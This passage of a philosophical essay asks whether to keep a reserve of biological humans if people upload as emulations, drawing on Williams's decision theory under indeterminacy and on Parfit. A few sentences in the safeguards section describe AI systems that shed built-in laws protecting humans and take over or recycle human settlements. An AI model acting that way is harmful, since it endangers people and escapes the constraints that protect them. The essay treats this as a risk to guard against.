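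Bostrom describes how selection could go much further. Emulations might learn to isolate parts of their minds and connect them to parts of other people's. A worker could then rent a better arithmetic module, hire another to handle language, and eventually hand over decisions about her own life. Anyone who insisted on doing all her own thinking might enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but she would lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody was conscious. Bostrom offers this scenario as a reason to doubt that evolution will keep producing things we value, not as a prediction.

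If he is right about the danger, the reserve would also protect against a risk other than dying in the scan. People could survive uploading and live happily as emulations for centuries, only for competition to replace them with something that felt nothing. Biological humans would then be the only people left, and any emulations who had cared about them would be gone.

### Possible safeguards

Moving emulations into space would relieve the pressure on Earth's land and climate, but it would also weaken the friendships and shared business that Hanson relied on to keep the peace. Light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, which would feel like almost six days to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. Conversation across the solar system would be slow for people in the reserve and almost impossible for the emulations. The two populations might leave each other alone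 for that reason, but neither would know much about the other's plans.

Moravec, who favoured this separation, gives a mixed account of its results in a section called "The Long Run". Earth remains a tame garden for the meek, and the companies' built-in laws might require them to help defend it. Out in space, companies that have lost contact with their parent firms rarely face situations where those laws apply, and the laws matter less as the companies redesign themselves. Former humans never had such laws. Both compete with neighbours that may eat them if they fall behind, and Moravec thinks this could be the usual fate of people who wait too long on Earth before they leave. Anyone who planned to upload at sixty would then face competitors with decades of practice, so waiting would be a greater disadvantage than it seems.

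He doesn't describe an attack on Earth in that section, and he expects most former humans to stay decent, partly because immortals would value a good reputation. But in the abstract of his article, he looks forward to a time when "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought", without making an exception for the Earth.

Built-in laws would be even harder to apply to emulations than to Moravec's robots. He argues that designers could make a robot enjoy serving humans, whereas enslaving a person takes force and indoctrination. An emulation starts with a person's motives, so engineers would have to alter somebody's mind to make it incapable of harming the reserve, and that person would have a strong case for refusing. Selection would also work against the laws wherever somebody could remove them. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) warns that AI systems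 free to ignore human life and property might defeat those that respected them, then recycle human settlements for raw materials. It compares the unconstrained systems to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost almost everything they didn't need for replication as researchers repeatedly copied them in a laboratory.

Wide ownership would at least give biological humans an income that didn't depend on finding work. Moravec mentions that in the early 1980s James Albus, who led the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec adds that people who squandered their shares could work for others. That would not be possible once emulations had taken the jobs, so a trust for the reserve would have to stop its members from selling their shares or their land. It would also have to choose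 its investments well. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. A trust that bought a little of everything, and hired emulated managers to find new firms early, might do better, though it would still depend on the courts to enforce its property rights.

Each of these safeguards needs somebody to enforce it. Bostrom argues that if competition leads towards disaster, a singleton may be the only way to avoid it in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and it need not be a world government. It could limit copying, which would keep wages up and prevent the least scrupulous families from taking over. It could also protect the reserve's land everywhere at once. With several independent powers,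 a country that restricted its emulations might lose ground to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about limits on AI. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule holds people back, the more they gain by evading it.

A singleton would be the strongest protection but also the most dangerous, because if it stopped caring about the reserve, biological humans would have no other power to turn to. Its officials would have to think fast enough to police emulations, so most of them would probably be emulations, and the same doubts about promises and changing values would apply. Biological humans could ask for a veto over any change to the reserve's protections. They would have to get it while emulations were still few and still needed their cooperation, and decide in advance what to do if the veto were ignored.

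## Whether hedging makes sense if there is no fact of the matter

The reserve is meant to protect humanity in case uploading is death. But survival might be vague as baldness is, with no fact about whether people who upload live or die. Fire insurance makes sense because a house either burns down or doesn't. If nothing about the brain, the scan or the program settles whether people who upload die, it is unclear what a reserve would insure against. One detailed theory of how to act in such cases implies that an official may have everyone upload or nobody upload, but must not divide the population.

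### The Cabinet

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that some events neither definitely end a life nor definitely leave it going. A pinprick doesn't end your life, but a bomb that blows you to pieces does, even if God puts the pieces back together at once. Other disruptions fall between these two in severity, and for some of them it may be indeterminate whether you would survive. Van Inwagen imagined a machine called the Cabinet so that he could discuss such cases without choosing a theory of personal identity. A person named Alpha walks in, and we call whoever walks out Omega. The dials are set so that it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, and each reader can imagine whatever setting would do this on their own theory.

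There may be no fact of the matter about whether an emulation is the same person as the patient. "The same person" might mean the same living organism, or it might mean whoever carries on someone's memories and character. If nothing in the world or in our use of the words favours either meaning, arguing about whether the emulation is the patient is like arguing about whether a man with thinning hair is bald when everyone already knows how many hairs he has.

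In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, J. Robert G. Williams (2014) asks whether Alpha, who cares only about herself, should accept an investment that a broker offers her just before she enters the Cabinet. If she pays about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. She would pay if she were sure of being Omega, and would spend the money on a last few nights of partying if she were sure that Omega was somebody else. Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the years after it, another +100 to the riches and +10 to the party.

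| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | −100 |
| **Refuse** | −100 + 100 + 10 = +10 | −100 + 10 = −90 |

If the Cabinet were merely dangerous, with a 50 percent chance of destroying Alpha and putting a new person in her place, she could average the values in each row. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so she should invest. But Alpha already knows everything the indeterminate Cabinet will do to her and isn't waiting to learn which column is correct, so she has no obvious probabilities to use in an average.

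### Choosing when nothing is left to find out

A sharpening is an admissible way of making a vague claim precise enough to be true or false. One sharpening of "bald" might draw the line at 5,000 hairs and another at 5,001. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. A man with no hair is bald on every sharpening, so he is determinately bald. Alpha is Omega on some sharpenings and not on others, so it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega.

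Alpha can work out which choice is best on any one sharpening. Williams therefore adopts a dominance principle, which permits an act only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Caprice, a rule whose name he takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, adds that every such act is permissible, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. Williams's own rule, Randomize, says that Alpha should choose at random, with her chance of choosing each act matching the share of sharpenings on which that act is best.

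Williams tests Randomize on a row of colour patches that shade from red to orange, and his numbers also fit gradual uploading. Suppose that 99 steps in the replacement of a brain are borderline, and that there are 100 equally good places, or sharpenings, to draw the line between survival and death. After the first borderline step, the patient has survived on 99 of the 100 sharpenings, so an observer will almost certainly judge that she has survived. The observer then drops the one sharpening that conflicts with this judgment, and the chance of the same verdict at the next step is 98 in 99. An observer who has judged that she survived the first 90 steps still has a 9 in 10 chance of judging that she survives the 91st. Someone who considered the 91st step without the earlier ones would have only a 9 percent chance of reaching that verdict. This may be why each replacement seems harmless to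 people who have accepted the previous one, even though the whole series might not be.

Earlier choices have to limit later ones, or Alpha could lose money for nothing. After she invests, the broker returns and offers her half her money back if she cancels Omega's payment. On the sharpenings where she is not Omega, accepting gains her $50 at no loss, so Caprice would allow it if she made each decision separately. She would then be $50 poorer overall, whether or not she is Omega. Williams avoids this by applying his rules to whole sequences of choices. Once Alpha has done something that makes sense only if she is Omega, she should ignore the sharpenings on which she isn't. On a bolder version of the theory, which he calls mind-making, she also comes to believe that she is Omega.

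Sarah Moss objects to holding people to their earlier choices in this way. As Lennertz (2022) describes her view, a person with an imprecise credence can identify with a precise one, even though the imprecise credence does not require it. She argues for this by analogy with moral dilemmas. Sartre wrote of a student torn between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. He might choose his mother, sincerely change his mind a month later, and enlist. He would have served neither cause as well as he could, but his second choice need not be irrational. If that is right, Alpha may also cancel her investment, as long as she has really changed her mind.

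A government could end up with a mixed population by judging that uploading is survival, letting half the country upload, and then changing its mind and keeping everyone else biological. On Williams's theory, the sequence as a whole would be wrong on every sharpening. On Moss's theory, each decision could be reasonable when the government made it, but the government could not plan the outcome as a hedge, because it would be acting on only one verdict at a time.

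### Why the theory rules out a reserve

Williams ends with a medical case to show that action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise". A patient is on the borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the doctor just didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be the sensible choice, since it could help without wasting much money that other patients need. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on the sharpenings where the patient is alive, and no treatment is best on the rest. The cheap treatment is best on none of them, so the doctor is not permitted to give it.

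The same reasoning applies to the country of ten million. Let f be the fraction of people who upload. On the sharpenings where uploading is survival, the total value of everyone's lives is 1 + 3f, which is highest when everybody uploads (f = 1). On those where uploading is death, the total is 1 − f, which is highest when nobody does (f = 0). So on every sharpening, one of these two policies is better than any mixture. An official may therefore choose universal uploading or none at all, but may not choose to keep a reserve.

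Being cautious about risk doesn't change this, because on each sharpening the official knows exactly what each policy will achieve. A larger total has a larger square root and a larger logarithm, so caution doesn't change which policy is best on either kind of sharpening.

The value of humanity's continuing, K, was the best reason for a small reserve under uncertainty, but it doesn't support one here either. If uploading is survival, humanity continues even if everyone uploads, so a reserve adds nothing. If uploading is death, keeping 1 percent of people biological secures K, but keeping everyone biological also secures it and saves the other 99 percent. The earlier argument depended on weighing a small loss in one case against a large gain in the other, which Williams's principle does not allow.

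Some rules for choosing without probabilities do give a mixture. Under minimax regret, 75 percent of people would upload, but the rule produces that figure by balancing the two cases. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that respects the dominance principle. The official first keeps only the policies that are best on at least one sharpening, then chooses the one with the best worst-case outcome. Universal uploading could give a total of 0 and universal staying always gives 1, so nobody would upload.

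Randomize gives stranger results. If 80 percent of sharpenings count uploading as survival, the official should have an 80 percent chance of choosing universal uploading. Yet the official may not decide to toss a coin weighted 80 to 20, because the toss is not the best option on any sharpening. Where uploading is survival, the toss has an expected total of 3.4, less than the 4 from universal uploading. Where it is death, the expected total is 0.2, less than the 1 from keeping everyone biological. Williams accepts this distinction between choosing at random and choosing to let a coin decide, though he finds it "both intriguing and puzzling".

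If citizens chose for themselves and followed Randomize, about eight million would upload and two million would stay. Individuals following the theory would therefore create a mixed population, but an official following it must not aim for one if only the total matters.

### Allowing for degrees and doubts

This result depends on how much you should believe a claim that you know is indeterminate. *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (Williams 2014) compares four theories that all use sharpenings but give different advice. Suppose the claim is that uploading is survival. On the first theory, you should completely reject it. On the second, you should accept it. On the third, your credence should equal the share of sharpenings on which it is true. On the fourth, which Williams uses for the Cabinet, none of that advice is determinately correct.

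The third theory makes hedging reasonable again. An official who knew that uploading counted as survival on 80 percent of sharpenings would have a credence of 0.8 in survival, and the earlier calculations would apply. A 1 percent reserve would be worthwhile if K were above 0.11.

The third theory also handles some easy choices well. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines promising to bring a bird something blue and having to choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You should clearly bring the spoon. If truth comes in degrees, the reason is that the spoon keeps your promise to a higher degree. It is hard to explain why the fork is worse if borderline claims are instead neither true nor false, or both true and false. Williams rates the third theory highest among those he considers that revise standard logic or the standard account of truth.

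But the official would still need a reason to think that the figure was 80 percent. Evidence about a hidden fact can raise or lower a credence, but we can't count the reasonable ways of using the word "survive" by experiment. Williams assumes that sharpenings have some measure and leaves open what determines it.

Averaging also lets trivial benefits settle grave choices. If uploading were survival on exactly 25 percent of sharpenings, universal uploading and universal staying would tie on the total value of lives. Adding a free concert ticket for each emulation would then make universal uploading the better choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang has pointed out that small improvements don't settle hard choices in this way. Someone torn between repaying a debt and helping their home village in an emergency is still torn if one option becomes slightly better. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy,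 Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that the same is true of choices under indeterminacy, which counts against averaging.

A hedger can also doubt that the question is indeterminate, without disputing Williams's theory. Few of the philosophers surveyed about teletransporters thought there was no fact of the matter, so complete confidence in that answer would be hard to defend. Williams notes that uncertainty and indeterminacy can affect the same decision and that we still need a theory for such cases. His method of working out a separate credence on each sharpening (each way of making the question precise) suggests one.

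Take an official who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the question has an answer, and who would then be 80 percent confident that the answer is survival. On the sharpenings that count uploading as survival whenever the matter is indeterminate, the official's overall credence in survival is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9.

On the others it is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4.

Both are above 0.25, the point at which uploading becomes better than staying, so universal uploading would be best on every sharpening if only the total mattered. If it also matters that humanity continues, a 1 percent reserve loses 0.026 and gains 0.1K on the first kind of sharpening, and loses 0.006 and gains 0.6K on the second. If K is above 0.26, keeping exactly that reserve is best on every sharpening, so the principle that ruled out the hedge would require it.

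Even someone certain that identity is indeterminate could be unsure whether emulations are conscious. That question is harder to regard as a matter of how we use words, although some philosophers think that consciousness has vague boundaries too. If there is a 10 percent chance that emulations feel nothing and K exceeds 0.26, a 1 percent reserve is again the best policy on the sharpenings where conscious emulations are the people who uploaded. On the other sharpenings, nobody should upload. An official could then permissibly keep a small reserve or forbid uploading, but could not permissibly let the last biological humans upload.

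### Reasons that hold on every sharpening

The official might value something that universal uploading would destroy whether or not uploading is survival, such as biological humanity. If uploading is survival, keeping 1 percent of people biological loses 0.03 in value, so the reserve is worth having if the continuation of biological humanity is worth more than that. The reserve would then be permissible, because it would be the best policy on some sharpenings. But like Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things, this is a reason for conservation rather than for hedging.

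Another example is a policy of free choice when 99 percent of citizens want to upload. If uploading is survival, letting the others stay biological reduces total value by 0.03, so free choice is permissible if avoiding compulsion is worth more than 0.03. For free choice also to be best on the sharpenings where uploading is death, avoiding compulsion would have to be worth more than 0.99, almost as much as everyone's biological lives together.

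The case for respecting people's choices is stronger if there is no fact about whether uploading is death than if we are merely uncertain. We may stop a man from drinking poison if he thinks it is water, because we know something he doesn't. But a woman who understands everything about the scan and regards her emulation as herself is not missing any fact that an official could tell her. An official who stopped her would be overruling her use of a vague word with another use that was no more correct. This supports letting people upload or stay biological as they wish, but not quotas or lotteries to keep the reserve of biological humans at a particular size.

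A better option is for people to wait until the end of their biological lives to upload. If they lose nothing by waiting, no other policy gives a higher total, whether uploading is survival or death. Waiting is therefore best however "survival" is made precise. It also keeps a biological population without assigning anyone to stay biological.

Williams adds a reason to choose such a policy whenever one is available. In one of his cases, Alpha can have a holiday and some luxuries in return for hard labour, which she can either do before she enters the Cabinet or leave for Omega. The two deals are morally the same if she is Omega, but if she isn't, the second makes somebody else do the work for her holiday. She should obviously do the work first, because that is determinately permissible. He concludes that we should make a judgment call about a borderline case only when no option is clearly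 permissible.

Waiting becomes worse as emulated life becomes more valuable. If 5 percent of people die suddenly before they can upload, waiting gains one biological life per person but loses 5 percent of an emulated one. On the sharpenings where uploading is survival, waiting is better only if an emulated life is worth less than twenty biological ones. If it is worth a hundred, people should upload immediately on those sharpenings and wait on the others, so the conflict returns.

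Adam Elga raised a puzzle that seems to count against postponing any such decision. The broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars, worth 1 on her scale, to wait five minutes before she chooses. She should surely take them, since she will have the same options afterwards. But she knows that she will then choose at random. On the sharpenings where she is Omega, waiting is therefore worth 56, less than the 100 from investing now. On the others it is worth −94, less than the −90 from refusing now. So on every sharpening, one of the immediate choices seems better than waiting.

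In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams answers that we can judge whole plans. Alpha would do better to wait and then invest than to invest now, and better to wait and then refuse than to refuse now, so she should wait whichever she goes on to do. For the same reason, a society could leave the choice about uploading to its children, if the delay brought some benefit. It would have a biological population in the meantime, but it would not intend to keep one forever.

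### Whether compromise is really forbidden

The dominance principle is open to question. Williams develops a theory that would make sense of people choosing at random in cases like Alpha's, and supports it by showing how well it handles other puzzles. He does not try to prove that people should choose this way.

A policy can be sensible under uncertainty even if it is best in no case. Suppose a doctor has three drugs for a painful rash. One will relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it and one will kill the patient, and the doctor doesn't know which is which. The doctor knows the first drug isn't the best of the three, but any sensible doctor would prescribe it. Williams can reply that this doctor has probabilities to weigh and Alpha has none. But an official without probabilities could care how far each policy falls short. If K is 10, the shortfalls are as follows.

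| Share who upload | Shortfall if uploading is survival | Shortfall if uploading is death |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 0 |
| 99 percent | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Everyone | 0 | 11 |

The 99 percent policy is never the best, but it falls short of the best policy by less than 1 in either case. An official who rejects it has to choose between a policy that falls short by 3 on some sharpenings and one that falls short by 11 on others.

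Williams could answer that this treats indeterminacy as a danger. No later event will show that the official chose wrongly, and anyone who condemns the choice relies on a sharpening no better than the official's. On his theory, the choice is permissible because it can't be criticized from a neutral position. A compromise is open to such criticism because it is wrong on every sharpening.

But Williams also argues that people who make such judgment calls have good reason for angst. They know the process is unreliable, because it could just as easily have led them to the opposite judgment. An equally well-informed colleague who went the other way will think them wrong. Williams treats this angst as a reason to avoid judgment calls where a clearly permissible option exists. With ten million lives at stake, the angst seems just as good a reason to prefer a policy that is nearly right on every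 sharpening to one that is perfect on some and disastrous on others.

An official who takes this view needs a rule for comparing shortfalls. The obvious one is minimax regret, though it has faults. Under that rule, only about 75 percent of people would upload when K is small, and the remaining 25 percent would be a far larger reserve than the tiny one in the table. There is a reasonable case for compromise, but there is not yet a good theory of how much to compromise.

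### If identity is not what matters

Williams assumes that what matters to Alpha is whether she will be Omega. He needs this assumption to rule out the simpler advice that she always ignore Omega's interests or always count them in full. If Alpha cares only about herself, she would be treating Omega as somebody else in the first case and as herself in the second, so either policy would treat an indeterminate case as a definite one.

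Derek Parfit rejected the assumption that identity matters, and held that Relation R (psychological continuity and connectedness) matters instead. If he was right, the sharpenings differ only in how they use a word. If the emulation had Relation R to the patient as fully as people ordinarily have it to their future selves, uploading would be as good as ordinary survival on every sharpening. Everybody should then upload, and there would be no risk about identity to insure against.

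Relation R can also hold more or less strongly. A poor scan might lose most of somebody's memories but leave their temperament unchanged. Suppose an emulated life with full connection were worth four times as much as staying biological, and its value fell in proportion to the connection. Uploading would then be better than staying as long as more than 25 percent of the connection survived. For a given quality of scan, the better choice would be the same for everyone, so this reasoning does not support having some people upload and others stay. It does mean that people could choose without deciding whether the emulation is really the patient.

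Some risks would remain even if Parfit was right about identity. If emulations have no experiences, they don't remember or intend anything in the sense that he cared about, and uploading destroys what matters. An imperfect scan might also lose something important without the emulation or its friends noticing. Both are uncertainties about facts, so a reserve of biological humans could protect against them.

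Philosophers also disagree about what has to cause the continuity. Relation R might require the normal cause (the continued existence of the brain), or it might allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thought any cause would do. Someone who insisted on the normal cause could agree with him that identity doesn't matter and still think destructive uploading was about as bad as death.

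Parfit might also be wrong. Gäb thinks there is a further fact about whose experiences the emulation has, and many people find it hard to believe that their own survival is unimportant. This doubt is a form of moral or philosophical uncertainty, so the earlier arguments about averaging and bargaining apply to it. But it only weakly supports keeping a reserve, since conscious emulations may carry humanity on even if they are new people. For someone who agrees with Parfit, the main reason to keep a reserve is therefore that emulations might not be conscious.

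### What a mixed world leaves undecided

If 99 percent of the world uploaded and 1 percent stayed biological, humanity would have survived under any precise definition of survival, because about 80 million biological humans would still be alive. That is roughly how many people there were three thousand years ago, when humanity clearly existed. There would still be no fact about whether most of the people alive before the transition survived it. If everyone uploaded, even humanity's survival might be indeterminate.

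Williams remarks that people care about who they are and whether they act rightly, not about determinacy for its own sake, but determinacy does matter to someone with a duty to fulfil. Suppose an official's job is only to make sure that humanity continues and that nobody has to upload, not to achieve the highest possible total. A reserve of willing people fulfils that duty on every sharpening, whereas universal uploading might not, even if everyone wanted it. Williams advises preferring what is clearly permissible, so this official should keep the reserve. The hedge is therefore much easier to defend as a minimum standard than as a way to get the best result.

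The law would still have to decide whether to treat people who uploaded as having survived. A man might upload while he owns a house, owes money and is halfway through a prison sentence. If he has survived, his emulation keeps the house, the debts and the rest of the sentence. If he has died, his creditors and heirs divide the estate, and the emulation is a new person who owns nothing and has committed no crime. A state that gave the house to his children and kept the emulation in prison would be acting wrongly however we define survival.

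Williams has a similar example. Alpha first accepts a holiday in exchange for hard labour that Omega will have to do, which is fair only if she is Omega. Later, to get more luxuries, she must impose labour on either Omega or a stranger, Beta, who would have much less to do. She chooses Beta, which is right only if she is not Omega. Each choice might be excusable alone, but together they are determinately wrong. A country that adopts one verdict for inheritance should therefore keep to it for debts, marriages and crimes.

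People could settle some of these questions before uploading. If a man pays his debts and serves his sentence first, nobody has to decide whether his emulation inherits them. He could also leave his house to his emulation in his will. The will is needed only if uploading is death, but the emulation gets the house either way, apart from any inheritance tax.

Fairness over a lifetime is harder to arrange. In a footnote to *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams notes that justice may require us not to concentrate suffering in a single person's life, and that when identity is vague, it can be indeterminate whether we have done so. A woman might spend sixty years in poverty and then upload, and her emulation might live comfortably. If they are one person, the good years help to make up for the bad ones. If they are two people, one had only hardship and the other has only comfort. A government that wants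 to help the people whose lives have gone worst cannot tell whether the emulation is among them.

The right to vote depends less on the past. If an emulation is conscious, reasons like an adult and lives under a country's laws, the usual case for giving it a vote applies whether it is forty years old or a week old. But whether all copies of a person should have to share one vote depends on how we make "same person" precise. If the copies count as the original person, they have no more claim to extra votes than anyone else, but if they count as a hundred new adults, each seems entitled to a full vote. The state would then need another reason to refuse, such as preventing rich people from buying elections by copying their supporters.

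How to divide resources depends on whether emulations matter morally as much as biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which gives digital minds nearly everything and humans a tiny share, comes close to the best outcome both for someone who wants the largest total welfare and for ordinary humans. If we are unsure which view is right, the compromise looks excellent. But if the moral status of emulations were indeterminate, Williams's principle would rule it out, because it is not quite the best on either view. The official would have to give everything to one side. That hardly seems wiser, which makes the ban on a small reserve less convincing too.

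Another possible response is precaution. In the same article, Williams mentions a principle of moral safety, on which it is wrong to risk acting wrongly. One could extend this to indeterminacy and avoid any act that is not determinately innocent. A cautious government would then ban destructive uploading, because it is not determinately different from killing. But refusing to upload a dying patient is not determinately different from letting her die when she could have lived, and deleting an emulation might also be killing. The principle gives no guidance when every option might be wrong.

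Schwitzgebel's advice to avoid making machines whose consciousness is in doubt would prevent many of these problems, but only if people followed it before making the first emulation, so it would come too late for a mixed world. The law could still forbid acts that are easy to avoid. If a company no longer wanted to run an emulation, for example, the law could make it store the file instead of deleting it, and leave open whether deletion would have been killing. But somebody would be living in the emulation's house, so courts would have to decide who owned it.
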